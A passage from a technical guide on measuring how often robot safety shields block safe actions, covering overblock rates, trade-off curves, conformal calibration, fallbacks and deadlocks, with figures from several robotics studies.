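An engineer can run a shield over existing recordings of robots at work without moving a robot. *CoreSense* (Li, 2026) does this with a gate that decides whether a robot may go ahead. The gate returns one of four decisions (proceed, observe again, abstain or escalate) and doesn't change motor commands.

Li calls a case nominal if the robot was working normally, and counts it as overblocked if the gate returns anything other than "proceed". The nominal overblock rate is the share of nominal cases that the gate overblocks, so it measures over-blocking per situation rather than per action. The opposite error is an unsafe proceed, where the gate lets the robot continue when it should not have.

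| Recorded on real robots, tested offline | Unsafe proceeds | Nominal overblock rate |
|---|---|---|
| Video, threshold fixed in advance | 30% (6 of 20) | 60% (12 of 20) |
| Video, calibrated threshold | 0% (0 of 20) | 100% (20 of 20) |
| Arm telemetry, protective stops | 0% | 36.1% |
| Arm telemetry, lost grips | 16.7% | 69.7% |

In the video tests, an AI model looked at still frames and rated its confidence that all was well. Li then used 40 other episodes to choose the lowest confidence threshold that kept unsafe proceeds at or below 5%. At that threshold, the gate blocked every episode, including the good ones, yet it would have looked preferable if judged only on unsafe proceeds.

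The telemetry consists of motor currents, speeds and temperatures from a UR3, a small industrial arm. The hazard labels come from protective stops, which are halts by the arm's own safety system. If the arm stopped for no good reason, the moment is still labeled a hazard, and a gate that would have let the arm continue is penalized. Li also acknowledges that one person wrote both the gate and the benchmark.

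### Trials without hazards

Labelling is trivial if no action the policy could propose is dangerous, because every override is then unnecessary. To set up such a test, an engineer might clear the floor, cap the robot's speed or replace glassware with plastic.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures a false-rejection rate in this way, on randomised simulated drives with no injected faults. When its monitor looked two steps ahead, the false-rejection rate was 2% and the overall rejection rate was 5%, which suggests that some rejections were justified even without injected faults. The battery study found that whether a policy reaches the danger depends on the path and height at which the robot carries its load, as well as on the layout of the scene. A trial that is free of hazards for one policy may therefore contain some for another, so the engineer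 should first run it without the shield to check.

Testing in an empty room also makes a shield look better than it is, because over-blocking is most likely near obstacles, where the margins matter. A trial with narrow gaps between foam blocks is still harmless and far more informative.

### Human demonstrations as a control

Many learned policies come with recordings of people doing the task by remote control. If a shield would have overridden a large share of those successful, mostly careful movements, it is probably too strict.

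Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEMANIP*, used human demonstrations to check a monitor that records violations of safety rules but doesn't override anything. One rule is that a robot must hold an object stably until it releases it. All their tests ran in simulation. In RoboCasa365, which simulates kitchen tasks, the monitor flagged 0.73% of rule checks on the demonstrations and 6.6% on the learned policies. In LIBERO, which simulates tabletop tasks, it flagged 0.10% and 0.8%. A high rate on the demonstrations would have meant that the monitor was mostly reporting noise. They didn't want a rate of zero either, because the human operators sometimes bumped into fixtures or set objects down hard.

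A person then reviewed all 81 cases the monitor had flagged in the demonstrations, along with 19 it had passed, and agreed with the monitor on all 100. This is strong evidence that the monitor raises few false alarms on demonstrations, but much weaker evidence that it misses nothing. The published rates imply roughly 18,000 checks, and the reviewer saw only 19 that passed. With no errors among those 19, the true error rate among passed cases could still be as high as 15% (at 95% confidence).

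Huang and colleagues also varied seven thresholds one at a time. Six made no difference to any verdict. The seventh sets how many frames of forbidden contact the monitor tolerates. The monitor agreed completely with the reviewer's labels at settings up to 20 frames, the researchers' chosen value, but agreement fell to 75% at 40 frames. An engineer can test a shield's margin against human labels in the same way.

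The monitor reads object positions and contacts directly from the simulator, but a real robot would have to estimate them with its sensors. Demonstrations also include only actions that people took. A policy proposes more unusual actions, so a shield that doesn't override the demonstrations may still over-block the policy.

Engineers can also use safe recordings to set a shield's threshold in advance. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, do this for language models, not robots. Their filter removes words that are likely to lead to a harmful text. They count a change as unnecessary if the text would have been safe without it, which is a false alarm, or type I error. They set the threshold using texts known to be safe, so that the filter changes at most a chosen share of them.

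The equivalent data for a robot would be supervised runs without the shield that ended safely. The usual rule for this kind of calibration is

(disturbed runs + 1) / (all runs + 1) ≤ the chosen limit.

With 100 safe runs and a limit of 5%, the threshold may disturb at most four of them. With fewer than 19 safe runs, no threshold satisfies the rule at that limit. The limit holds only for new runs of the same kind, and it doesn't restrict how many hazards the shield misses.

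### A reference shield with better information

Some over-blocking comes from poor sensing. To find it, an engineer can run a second shield that has the exact state and label an override unnecessary if that shield would have allowed the action. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) mainly measures the share of safe actions a filter must refuse because it works from a compressed representation. It also includes a reference shield of this kind, which reads a block's position from the simulator. On hardware, a motion-capture system could supply the positions, though it costs money and covers only one room.

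A reference shield can't reveal over-blocking that it shares with the shield under test. If a reference for the cart's shield had perfect sensors but used the same model, it would still forbid full speed two cells from an empty zone, so the override would count as necessary.

### Three numbers from the labelled log

Suppose an engineer has labelled all 8,000 steps of the invented log from the previous section by replaying them.

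| | Overridden | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 120 | 10 | 130 |
| Safe | 240 | 7,630 | 7,870 |
| Total | 360 | 7,640 | 8,000 |

Three figures follow from this table.

- The unnecessary share of overridden steps is 240 ÷ 360, or 67%. Its complement, 33%, is the shield's precision.
- The over-blocking rate is 240 ÷ 7,870, or 3.0%.
- The share of hazards caught is 120 ÷ 130, or 92%. Statisticians call this recall.

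The same 240 steps are 67% of the 360 overridden actions but 3.0% of the 7,870 safe ones. Only 1.6% of proposed actions here are hazardous, so even a small error rate on the safe actions produces more overrides than all the hazards together.

If *p* is the share of proposed actions that are hazards, *o* the over-blocking rate and *r* the share of hazards caught, then

unnecessary share = o(1 − p) / (o(1 − p) + rp).

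Keeping *o* at 3.0% and *r* at 92% and changing only how often the policy proposes hazards gives the following.

| Hazards among proposed actions | Unnecessary share of overridden steps |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% |
| 1.6% (the invented log) | 67% |
| 10% | 23% |

So the unnecessary share can fall from 97% to 23% without any change to the shield. A shield can look precise simply because the policy is reckless and the room is crowded. The over-blocking rate is therefore better for comparing shields or test sites, although it still depends on which safe actions the policy proposes. The unnecessary share is more useful to the people who work beside the robot, who may start to ignore the shield or ask someone to turn it off if two in three interventions are pointless. Either figure needs to be reported with the share of hazards caught, because the "transparent" shield mentioned earlier would have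 a perfect over-blocking rate.

Ahmed and Begum published counts that show the opposite pattern, apparently from simulated runs. They tested a variant of their monitor that gave equal weight to its three criteria. The test covered 26,977 states, 70% of which were unsafe. Of the states the variant flagged, 70.3% were unsafe, but flagging every state would have given a precision of 69.9%. It flagged 7,979 of the 8,133 safe states, an over-blocking rate of 98%. Their full monitor flagged only 1.6% of the safe states. That rate may be higher on new runs, because they trained one of the monitor's components on 270 runs with the same split between safe and unsafe as the test, and these may have been the same runs.

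Li's telemetry results are closer to the invented log. The gate caught every protective stop, let 61.9% of all cases proceed and blocked 36.1% of the nominal ones. These figures imply that protective stops made up about 3% of the cases and that about 92% of the gate's blocks were unnecessary.

The ten missed hazards are the hardest entry in the table to fill because they are among the 7,640 steps at which the shield did nothing. A random sample of 500 of those steps has about an even chance of containing none of them. It is more efficient to check every collision and near miss, plus the steps where the shield's number came closest to its threshold. The report should state how the engineer chose the steps, since the sample is not random.

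Errors in the labels matter more for a good shield than for a poor one. Suppose the replay has the same blind spot as Ahmed and Begum's twin and labels 8% of the necessary overrides as unnecessary. The share of overrides labeled unnecessary in the invented log would rise only from 67% to 69%. If 330 of the 360 overridden steps had been hazards, the same error rate would raise that share from 8% to 16%.

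## Comparing shields at the same level of protection

An engineer can always lower a shield's over-blocking rate by shrinking its margin, but the shield then misses more hazards. The over-blocking rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a shield is accurate or merely lenient.

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, tested two monitors on a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle. One monitor read the car's true position and the other used camera images. Both were checked against an exact numerical solution. The published shares imply that the image-based monitor rejected 2.7% of the safe states and the other rejected 1.0%. However, the image-based monitor missed only about 1% of the unsafe states, while the other missed 5%. Moving either monitor's threshold would have changed both of its error rates,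 so these results don't show which monitor is better.

### The trade-off curve

A trade-off curve plots the over-blocking rate against the share of hazards missed, with one point for each threshold or margin. An engineer can draw it from a labelled log that includes the number the shield compares with its threshold:

1. Choose a range of thresholds, from one that overrides almost everything to one that overrides almost nothing.
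2. At each threshold, count the hazards that would pass and the safe actions the shield would override.
3. Divide by the total number of hazards and the total number of safe actions, and plot the pair.
4. Do the same for the other shield on the same proposed actions, and compare the two at the miss rate the job allows.

In the invented log from earlier, the shield missed 10 of 130 hazards (7.7%) and over-blocked 3.0% of safe actions. Suppose a second shield over-blocks only 1.5% but misses 26 hazards (20%). The engineer tightens the second shield's threshold until it also misses 10, and its over-blocking rate rises to 4.5%, higher than the first shield's 3.0% at the same level of protection.

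The curve can be very steep. In another simulated task from Nakamura and colleagues, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. One of the shields estimated the risk of each action and intervened when it exceeded a set limit. Lowering the limit from 0.1 to 0.05 cut the runs with a toppled block from 28% to 22%, or three fewer runs out of 50. But the runs in which the robot toppled nothing and never lifted the green block rose from 4% to 70%. Testing only one of these limits would not have shown how strongly the limit affects whether the robot completes the task.

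Replaying a log with different margins keeps the robot's path fixed. On a running robot, each new margin changes the path, so each point on the curve needs new runs.

### Two rules, each at its own margin

*Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* did this with new runs for each margin. All runs were in simulation because experiments with live batteries need dedicated safety equipment. A simulated robot controlled by OpenVLA, an openly available vision-language-action model, carried groceries past a battery module with two exposed terminals 50 mm apart. A conducting load can short the battery only if it comes close to both terminals at once, so an episode counted as a near-short if the load came within 20 mm of both. Each setting was tested in 192 episodes with matched random seeds.

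An either-terminal rule overrides an action if the load would come within the margin of at least one terminal. A both-terminals rule, which is closer to the physics, overrides it only if the load would come within the margin of both. When the researchers applied both rules to unshielded runs at a margin of 20 mm, the either-terminal rule would have overridden 10.9% of steps and the both-terminals rule 0.2%. The either-terminal rule looks about fifty times as restrictive by override rate alone.

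| Simulated, robot retreats when overridden | Near-shorts at a 5 mm margin | Better-suited margin | Near-shorts at that margin | Task success at that margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both-terminals rule | 31.2% | 20 mm | 1.6% | 42.7% |
| Either-terminal rule | 8.0% | 10 mm | 1.6% | 44.3% |

Without a shield, 26.9% of episodes had a near-short and 44.8% completed the task. With a 5 mm margin, the either-terminal rule appears about four times as protective as the both-terminals rule. With suitable margins, each rule had near-shorts in three of 192 episodes, and the difference in task success was too small to separate them. The load had to approach one terminal before it could approach both, so an either-terminal rule with enough margin stopped the same episodes. A task that requires passing close to a single terminal could still favour the both-terminals rule.

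The margins tested also have to be closely spaced. With the terminals 38 mm apart, a combination of the two rules seemed to have a small advantage in task success when the researchers had tested the either-terminal rule only at margins of 5 and 10 mm. That rule's near-shorts fell from 12.0% to 2.1% between those margins. Once the researchers added margins in between, the remaining difference in task success was 1.6 percentage points, well within chance.

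The definition of harm can also change the ranking. On a different set of simulated benches, the researchers rescored the same episodes with a near-short defined as 50 mm instead of 20 mm, and the apparent order of the two rules reversed. An engineer should settle on this definition before looking at any curve.

Errors in the shield's measurements shift the whole curve. The battery study normally gave the shield exact positions and sizes. When the researchers added a persistent error of typically 10 mm to the assumed size of the load, near-shorts under the either-terminal rule rose from 1.6% to 12.0%, while the intervention rate fell slightly, from 1.7% to 1.5%. A margin chosen in simulation may therefore give less protection on hardware without any rise in the intervention rate.

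### Conformal calibration

Instead of sweeping every threshold, an engineer can choose a miss rate and use conformal calibration to calculate the threshold that achieves it. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) used this method to tune warning systems for drivers and for robotic grasping, with data from a simulator. More recent work applies it to shields that learn from images.

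Suppose the shield gives each proposed action a danger score and overrides any action whose score reaches a threshold. Calibration then works as follows.

1. Collect *n* hazards that nobody used to train the shield. Take only one per episode, so that they are independent.
2. Let the shield score each hazard.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. The lowest belong to the hazards that look safest to the shield.
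4. Choose the acceptable miss rate δ and calculate k = δ(n + 1), rounded down.
5. Use the k-th smallest score as the threshold.

With 50 hazards and a miss rate of 12%, k is 0.12 × 51 = 6.12, rounded down to 6. The threshold is the sixth-lowest score, and the shield would have missed the five hazards that scored below it.

The method works because a new hazard of the same kind is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Fifty scores leave 51 places for a new one, and six of those lie below the sixth-lowest score, so the chance that the shield misses the new hazard is 6/51, or 11.8%. A poor score gives the same miss rate, but it needs a threshold so strict that the shield also overrides many safe actions. Once calibration brings two shields to the same level of protection, the remaining difference in over-blocking reflects how well each one separates hazards from safe actions.

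The number of hazards limits how low a miss rate an engineer can ask for. If k is zero there is no threshold to pick, so a 2% miss rate needs at least 49 hazards and a 0.2% rate needs 499. The calculated rate is an average over many possible sets of calibration data, so a particular shield's true miss rate can be higher or lower. With 50 hazards and a 12% target, it lies between about 5% and 20% in nine cases out of ten.

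The new hazards also have to resemble the ones used for calibration. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simulated quadcopter in a room with four pillars, using 25 crashes for calibration and a target miss rate of 5%. When every calibration flight started on one side of the room, the miss rate climbed as more test flights started on the other side. When a quarter of the calibration flights started on that other side, the miss rate stayed close to 5% whatever the mix of test flights.

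A shield can itself cause such a shift, because overrides change which hazards the robot meets. In the same simulated room, the unmodified quadcopter crashed in 52% of flights. When Feldman and colleagues constrained its planner to avoid the region their calibration had marked as dangerous, it still crashed in 32%, now mostly at the corners of the pillars, where the calibration data held few crashes. When it instead followed its usual plan until a warning and then steered towards a recorded safe flight, it crashed in 14%. An engineer should therefore count missed hazards again with the shield on.

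*When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a shield that adapts to changing conditions by comparing its predictions with what the robot then observes and becoming more cautious as the errors grow. Since such a shield has no fixed level of caution, an engineer can compare it with others only by the miss rate it achieves during a run.

### The same miss rate on a real robot

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) calibrated two shields on a physical Franka robot arm. The arm tilted a bottle that was either empty or filled with rice, and the shield had to prevent spills. One shield used only a camera, which couldn't see into the opaque bottle. The other also used a touch sensor on the gripper's finger. Each shield predicted the probability of a spill and stopped the arm if the probability reached a threshold.

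To calibrate the shields, the researchers let the arm spill rice 50 times and recorded the probability each shield had assigned to the movement that caused the spill. With a target miss rate of 12%, the thresholds were 0.02 for the camera-only shield and 0.24 for the one with touch. They then tested each shield in 50 new trials with a full bottle and 50 with an empty one.

| Measured on hardware, 50 trials each | Camera only | Camera and touch |
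|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the spill probability | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Full bottle: missed spills | 14% | 14% |
| Empty bottle: harmless pours blocked | 82% | 40% |

Both shields missed seven of 50 spills, close to the target, but the camera-only shield blocked twice as many harmless pours. The camera-only shield had assigned a probability below 0.2 to more than half of the movements that caused spills, so with a shared threshold of 0.24 it would have missed most of them while blocking fewer empty bottles.

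The 82% and 40% are shares of whole pours. A rate per proposed action would be lower, because the shield checked several movements during each pour and the trial ended at the first override.

### The overlap: how much a shield is forced to block

Part of the over-blocking comes from the limited information a shield receives. Kim and colleagues' camera can't distinguish a full bottle from an empty one, so a shield that relies on it has to treat both alike. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* quantifies this effect with a number called the overlap.

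These shields base their decisions on a latent, a short list of numbers that a neural network produces by compressing camera images and other sensor readings. The latent often comes from a world model, a network that predicts how the latent will change when the robot acts. If a safe situation and a dangerous one have the same latent, the shield has to make the same decision in both.

In a real log, no two latents are exactly equal, so the researchers sort the logged actions into cells. Each cell holds actions of a similar kind, proposed at similar latents. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains at least one hazard. Suppose there are three cells:

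| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 10 |

Cells B and C contain hazards, and 50 of the 100 safe actions are in those cells, so the overlap is 50%.

The overlap is a lower bound on over-blocking for any shield that makes one decision per cell and misses no logged hazard. To see why, let cell *j* hold a_j safe actions and b_j hazards. Missing no hazard means overriding every cell with b_j ≥ 1, and this also overrides all the safe actions in those cells. Their share of all safe actions is

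overlap = (sum of a_j over cells with b_j ≥ 1) / (sum of a_j over all cells).

A shield that overrides exactly those cells reaches the bound, so no better bound of this kind exists.

The overlap can overstate over-blocking. The single hazard in cell B adds 30 points to it, although a shield allowed to miss one hazard in 11 could allow every action in that cell. A trained shield can also separate safe from dangerous actions within a cell, so its over-blocking rate can be well below the overlap. The overlap also depends on cell size, and would fall to zero if the cells were so small that each held a single action. It is therefore best used to compare latents on the same log with the same number of cells. It needs only labelled actions, so an engineer could calculate it from a real robot's log before choosing a shield.

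### Three latents in a simulated maze

The maze study applied the overlap and conformal calibration to a ball that a planner steers through a U-shaped maze. The walls are fixed, but a block appears at a random place in each episode, and only the camera images show it. An action consists of five pushes. If the shield overrides it, the ball brakes. An action counts as a hazard if the ball touches the block or a wall during the pushes or while braking afterwards. All data came from 3,000 simulated episodes of random actions, and 16.8% of the actions were hazards.

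The researchers compared three ways of giving a shield its latent:

- The planner latent comes from the world model the planner uses, which they trained without any safety labels.
- The joint latent comes from the same kind of world model, with safety labels added to its training.
- The safety latent comes from a separate, smaller network that they trained on safety labels alone.

They trained the same small classifier on each latent to produce a danger score and calibrated the score to a miss rate of 2%. The calibration used one hazard from each of 598 episodes, so k was 0.02 × (598 + 1) = 11.98, rounded down to 11.

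| Simulated, target miss rate 2% | Planner latent | Joint latent | Safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Hazards missed | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards caused by the block missed | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions overridden | 30% | 32% | 16% |

The latent with the lowest overlap also gave the least over-blocking. Doubling the number of cells lowered the overlap to 84–86%, 78–81% and 37%, and the safety latent still had by far the lowest.

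The shields have equal miss rates but differ greatly in how well they protect against the block. Most hazards in the maze evidently come from the fixed walls, which a shield can avoid using the ball's position and speed. The researchers built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block was, so that the same action was safe in one and a hazard in the other. With the planner latent, the shield treated both scenes the same in every pair, overriding the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and in neither scene of the other 116. An engineer who cares about a rare kind of hazard should therefore calibrate on that kind separately, even though this takes more data.

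The study also gives over-blocking at several target miss rates, which are points on the trade-off curve. The last row is its reference shield, which has access to the exact state.

| Safe actions overridden, by target miss rate (simulated) | 0.2% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner latent | 67% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 4% |
| Joint latent | 64% | 43% | 32% | 20% | 4% |
| Safety latent | 28% | 21% | 16% | 11% | 4% |
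| Exact state (reference) | 60% | 38% | 26% | 16% | 5% |

All four shields look the same at a miss rate of 20%, and the safety latent has an advantage only when the requirement is stricter. At a 2% miss rate, the shield that used the exact state did worse than the one that used the safety latent, although the exact state contains everything relevant. Its classifier probably made poor use of that input, so the table compares the shields as trained and doesn't show the best result possible with each input.

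### From logged actions to a planner's actions

The researchers then let the planner drive the ball with each shield in turn, in 150 simulated episodes. The outcomes below are for the 109 episodes in which the block did not cut the ball off from its goal.

| Simulated, 109 episodes with a reachable goal | Goal reached | Stopped short | Ended in contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 72% | 0% | 28% |
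| Planner latent | 39% | 61% | 0% |
| Joint latent | 32% | 68% | 0% |
| Safety latent | 72% | 22% | 6% |
| Exact state (reference) | 74% | 22% | 4% |

The unshielded planner and the planner with the best shield both reached 72% of the goals. The unshielded failures were all contacts, while most of the failures with the shield were timeouts in which the ball touched nothing. Reporting only the percentage of goals reached would therefore suggest, wrongly, that the shield made no difference.

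Over-blocking on the logged actions predicted these results only roughly. The shield with the exact state overrode 26% of safe logged actions and the shield with the planner latent overrode 30%, yet they stopped the ball short in 22% and 61% of episodes. The log consists of random pushes, whereas a planner heads for the goal and so proposes different actions in different places. The shield on the safety latent also used a different classifier in these runs, which overrode 19% of safe logged actions instead of 16%.

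The 2% miss rate has the same limitation, because the calibration hazards also came from random pushes. For a physical robot, both the calibration hazards and the safe actions should come from the policy the robot will use.

### The fallback changes the result

Two shields with the same rule and margin can perform very differently if they use different fallbacks after an override. The battery study compared four fallbacks in simulation. Holding cancels the commanded movement. Retreating moves the load away from the terminals. Projection looks for a small correction that satisfies the rule. Sampled search tries a fixed list of alternatives, starting with those closest to the policy's command. The results below are for the both-terminals rule at a margin of 20 mm.

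| Simulated | Task success | Episodes with a near-short | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 44.8% | 26.9% | – |
| Holding | 14.6% | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Retreating | 42.7% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Projection | 46.9% | 14.1% | 1.7% |
| Sampled search | 50.0% | 21.9% | 3.5% |

Holding lowered task success by 28 percentage points compared with retreating and gave no extra protection. It also raised the override rate tenfold, probably because a robot that holds still stays where the policy's next proposal breaks the rule again. The other two rules showed the same pattern, with losses of about 30 points. When the researchers placed the battery module at random and kept margins they had chosen elsewhere, task success fell from 75.5% to 54.2% with holding and to 70.3% with retreating.

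Projection and sampled search preserved task success but allowed many more near-shorts. They change the policy's command as little as possible, so the load stays close to the limit. Some of their successes may also be unsafe, since the study counts a task as completed even if a near-short occurred during it.

However, the researchers varied the margin with retreating as the fallback, but compared the four fallbacks at only one margin for each rule. Projection might have come closer to retreating with a wider margin, just as the two rules performed similarly once each had a suitable margin. The case against holding is stronger, because at the tested margin it did worse on task success and no better on near-shorts.

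A shield can also fail because its fallback doesn't work, even when it intervenes in time. In a second hardware experiment by Kim and colleagues, the Franka arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and the shield had to lift it before the wax overheated. A shield trained only on ordinary camera images left the pan on the hotplate in 17 of 20 trials. Another shield also received only camera images but was trained to predict infrared images, which show heat. It lifted the pan in all 20 trials. A third shield, with an infrared camera on the robot, also lifted it every time but waited until the wax was closer to the limit.

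## Finding the stalls that the override rate misses

A fallback can work as designed and still leave the robot stopped partway through its task. In the invented log, the four stuck robots had the same 3.3% override rate as four that finished in 30 seconds, but each stood still for 38 seconds. Together they lost 152 of the log's 800 seconds, or 19%. To find this lost time, an engineer has to check the robot's movement as well as the shield's decisions.

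### A definition that works on a log

A stall is a period when the robot makes no progress on an unfinished task. For a mobile robot, a workable test needs thresholds for speed, duration and distance from the goal. For example, the robot is stalled if it has moved slower than 0.05 m/s for at least 5 seconds while more than 0.3 metres from its goal.

An engineer can set the speed threshold by parking the robot and recording the speed its sensors report, which is rarely exactly zero. The duration threshold should be longer than any pause the task requires, such as waiting for a lift door, and human demonstrations show how long those pauses last. The distance threshold should match the one used to define success.

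The report should also say when a stall begins. If the clock starts only after the five seconds have passed, the invented log contains 132 seconds of stalled time instead of 152. Useful totals are the number of episodes with a stall, the stalled time, and the number of times a person had to free the robot. Policies can also get stuck without a shield, so the same test has to run on unshielded episodes for comparison.

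### What the log shows in each case

Robots stop for different reasons, and each leaves a different trace.

| | Policy proposes | Robot does | Shield does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | movement | stops, then drives on | overrides until the hazard has gone |
| Deadlock | movement | stands still | overrides every step |
| Oscillation | movement | goes back and forth | switches on and off |
| Empty set of allowed actions | movement | whatever the software does by default | finds no action to allow |
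| Passive policy | no movement | stands still | lets every action pass |

Braking is part of the shield's job, and it counts as a stall only if it lasts longer than the chosen duration. Oscillation is the chattering described earlier when it keeps the robot from making progress. An engineer can recognise it when the inputs change rapidly but the robot has little net movement.

*The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2022) defines a robot that takes velocity commands as deadlocked when the shield's output is zero although the policy's command is not. For robots that take acceleration commands, *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2019) also requires the robot's speed to be zero, because a robot with zero acceleration may be coasting.

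The policy was passive on the four stuck robots in the invented log. After the shield braked them, the policy itself proposed standing still, so the shield had nothing to override.

If the four robots had instead been in deadlock, the shield would have overridden another 380 steps in each episode, and the per-step rate would have risen from 4.5% to 23.5%. Each long override would still have counted as one event, so the log would still show 1.5 events per minute and overrides in 60% of episodes. The per-step rate therefore reveals deadlocks but not passive policies, and the event counts reveal neither.

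### Completion times when some episodes never finish

Stalls also distort the average completion time, because a robot still stuck at the time limit has no completion time. In the invented log, 12 episodes finished in 30 seconds, four finished in 50 seconds and four reached the 60-second limit.

Averaging only the finished episodes gives 35 seconds. This average makes a shield look faster if it stalls the robot on hard episodes. If the four 50-second episodes had also stalled, the average would have dropped to 30 seconds, even though only 12 episodes would have finished instead of 16.

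Counting each stuck robot as 60 seconds gives a mean of 40 seconds. That figure is valid if the report calls it the mean time capped at 60 seconds, but it depends on the limit. With a limit of 120 seconds and the same four robots stuck, the mean would be 52 seconds.

The median is 30 seconds under either limit, because more than half of the robots had finished by then. Reporting the share of episodes finished by each point in time is better still, because it shows both how many robots finished and how long they took. Here the share is 60% by 30 seconds and 80% by 50 seconds, with no more finishing after that. If a supervisor ended some episodes early, for instance because a battery ran low, the Kaplan–Meier method from medical statistics can estimate these shares. It assumes that the early endings were unrelated to how the robot was doing, so it doesn't suit episodes that the supervisor stopped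 because the robot looked stuck.

### Why barrier-function shields deadlock

Grover and colleagues show how a barrier-function shield, by making the smallest possible correction, can bring a robot to rest far from its goal.

In their 2022 analysis, each robot has a simple policy that drives it straight towards its goal. The shield keeps every pair of robots at least a distance *D* apart, using the barrier function h = d² − D², where *d* is the current distance between the two. It lets *h* fall no faster than γh per second, where γ is a positive constant, and splits this allowance equally between the two robots. Each robot then executes the velocity closest to the one its policy proposed. The solution has the form

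u = û + ½ Σ μ_j (p − p_j),

where *û* is the proposed velocity, *u* the executed one, *p* the robot's own position and *p_j* the position of robot *j*. The number μ_j is zero unless robot *j* is restricting the movement, and never negative. So every robot that gets in the way adds a push directly away from itself.

In deadlock *u* is zero, so the pushes exactly cancel the proposed velocity. A push is present only if the robot is approaching its neighbour as fast as the limit allows. A stationary robot approaches at zero speed, and the limit is zero only where *h* is zero. Deadlocked robots are therefore exactly *D* apart, at the edge of the safe set.

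Suppose two robots drive towards each other, each with its goal behind the other, with D = 0.5 metres and γ = 4 per second. When they are 1 metre apart, the shield limits each robot to 0.75 m/s. The limit falls to 0.18 m/s at 0.6 metres and to zero at 0.5 metres. Neither robot turns aside, because the policy proposes no sideways movement and the shield's smallest correction adds none. In theory, the robots keep slowing but never stop completely, which is another reason to test for a low speed rather than zero.

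Grover and colleagues prove that two robots lined up like this always end in deadlock, even if one robot's policy drives it towards its goal much harder than the other's. Perfect alignment is rare in practice, but three physical Khepera robots, which are small wheeled laboratory robots, also got stuck with this kind of shield, and somebody had to free them by hand. A small nudge can free the robots, but they can get stuck again.

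The same balance can arise with a single robot and a pillar. If the pillar stands on the straight line to the goal, the shield reduces the forward speed to zero, and nothing makes the robot steer around the pillar. Random obstacle placement seldom produces this layout, so a test for deadlocks should include at least one obstacle directly between the robot and its goal.

Doorways and narrow corridors are also worth including. Chandra, Zinage and colleagues (2023), in *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games*, attribute deadlocks to symmetry in such places. They tested their method in a doorway, a hallway and a corridor intersection with small racing cars, a wheeled Jackal and a four-legged Spot, and recorded collisions, stop time and time to goal. They also review the usual ways of breaking the symmetry. Random nudges are the simplest but take the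 robots further off their paths. Fixed rules such as keeping to the right work better, though many fail with more than three robots.

### Deadlock at full speed

Newer shields still deadlock. In *Reachability Barrier Networks*, Kim, Sharpless and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to approximate a barrier function for three vehicles at once and tested it on small wheeled robots called TurtleBots. Each robot had to reach a series of goals while staying at least 0.4 metres from the others. The robots deadlocked under every barrier-function shield in the experiment.

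The TurtleBots always drove at 0.4 m/s and the shield could only change their steering, so a deadlocked pair kept moving without getting closer to its goals. This stall eventually led to a collision, after the pair left the region the networks had been trained on.

To catch deadlocks, the researchers checked whether two robots had kept nearly the same heading for 100 steps, or one second. If so, both robots turned away from each other for another 100 steps, still under the shield's control. This is a reasonable trigger for running robots, since a false alarm delays them by only about a second. It would overcount deadlocks if used as a measurement, because two robots driving in parallel towards their goals also meet the condition.

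For robots that never stop, an engineer can measure progress instead of speed. The robot counts as stalled if the remaining length of its path has shrunk by less than a set amount over a set window. The window has to be longer than ordinary manoeuvres take. A TurtleBot that turns at up to 1.1 radians per second needs about 2.9 seconds to turn around, so with a one-second window it would be counted as stalled whenever the next goal lay behind it.

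The experiment also varied γ, which sets how quickly the robots may approach the limit. The table compares the network with an exact solution that accounts for only the nearest other robot.

| Measured on hardware, per minute | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network for three robots: goals reached | 12.6 | 29.2 | 30.6 |
| Network for three robots: collisions | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Exact solution for pairs: goals reached | 5.4 | 20.6 | 24.4 |
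| Exact solution for pairs: collisions | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| No shield: goals reached | 20.8 | 20.8 | 20.8 |
| No shield: collisions | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 |

At γ = 0, robots using the pairwise shield had no collisions and reached about a quarter as many goals as the unshielded robots. Raising γ to 0.5 nearly quadrupled their goals and led to one collision in five minutes of driving. The unshielded goal count is a poor upper limit, because every collision forced all three robots to stop and separate. The deadlock routine also helped robots reach goals, so the counts don't show how well each shield would have done without it.

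### A shield that keeps the robot on the wrong side

A shield can also hold a robot back for an entire episode without a clear moment of deadlock. *Winning a Won Game* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that had to jump across a 25-centimetre gap. Its policy could only walk in the right direction, so any jump had to come from the shield's corrections.

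The study compared three shields. The first only avoids failures, such as a fall. The second also requires that the robot can still reach the far side safely. The third further requires that the robot can stay safe there after landing. In simulation, an adversary pushed the robot's body with up to 30 newtons.

| Simulated, 1,000 episodes each | No failure | Reached the far side | Crossed and stayed safe |
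|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid failure | 85.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
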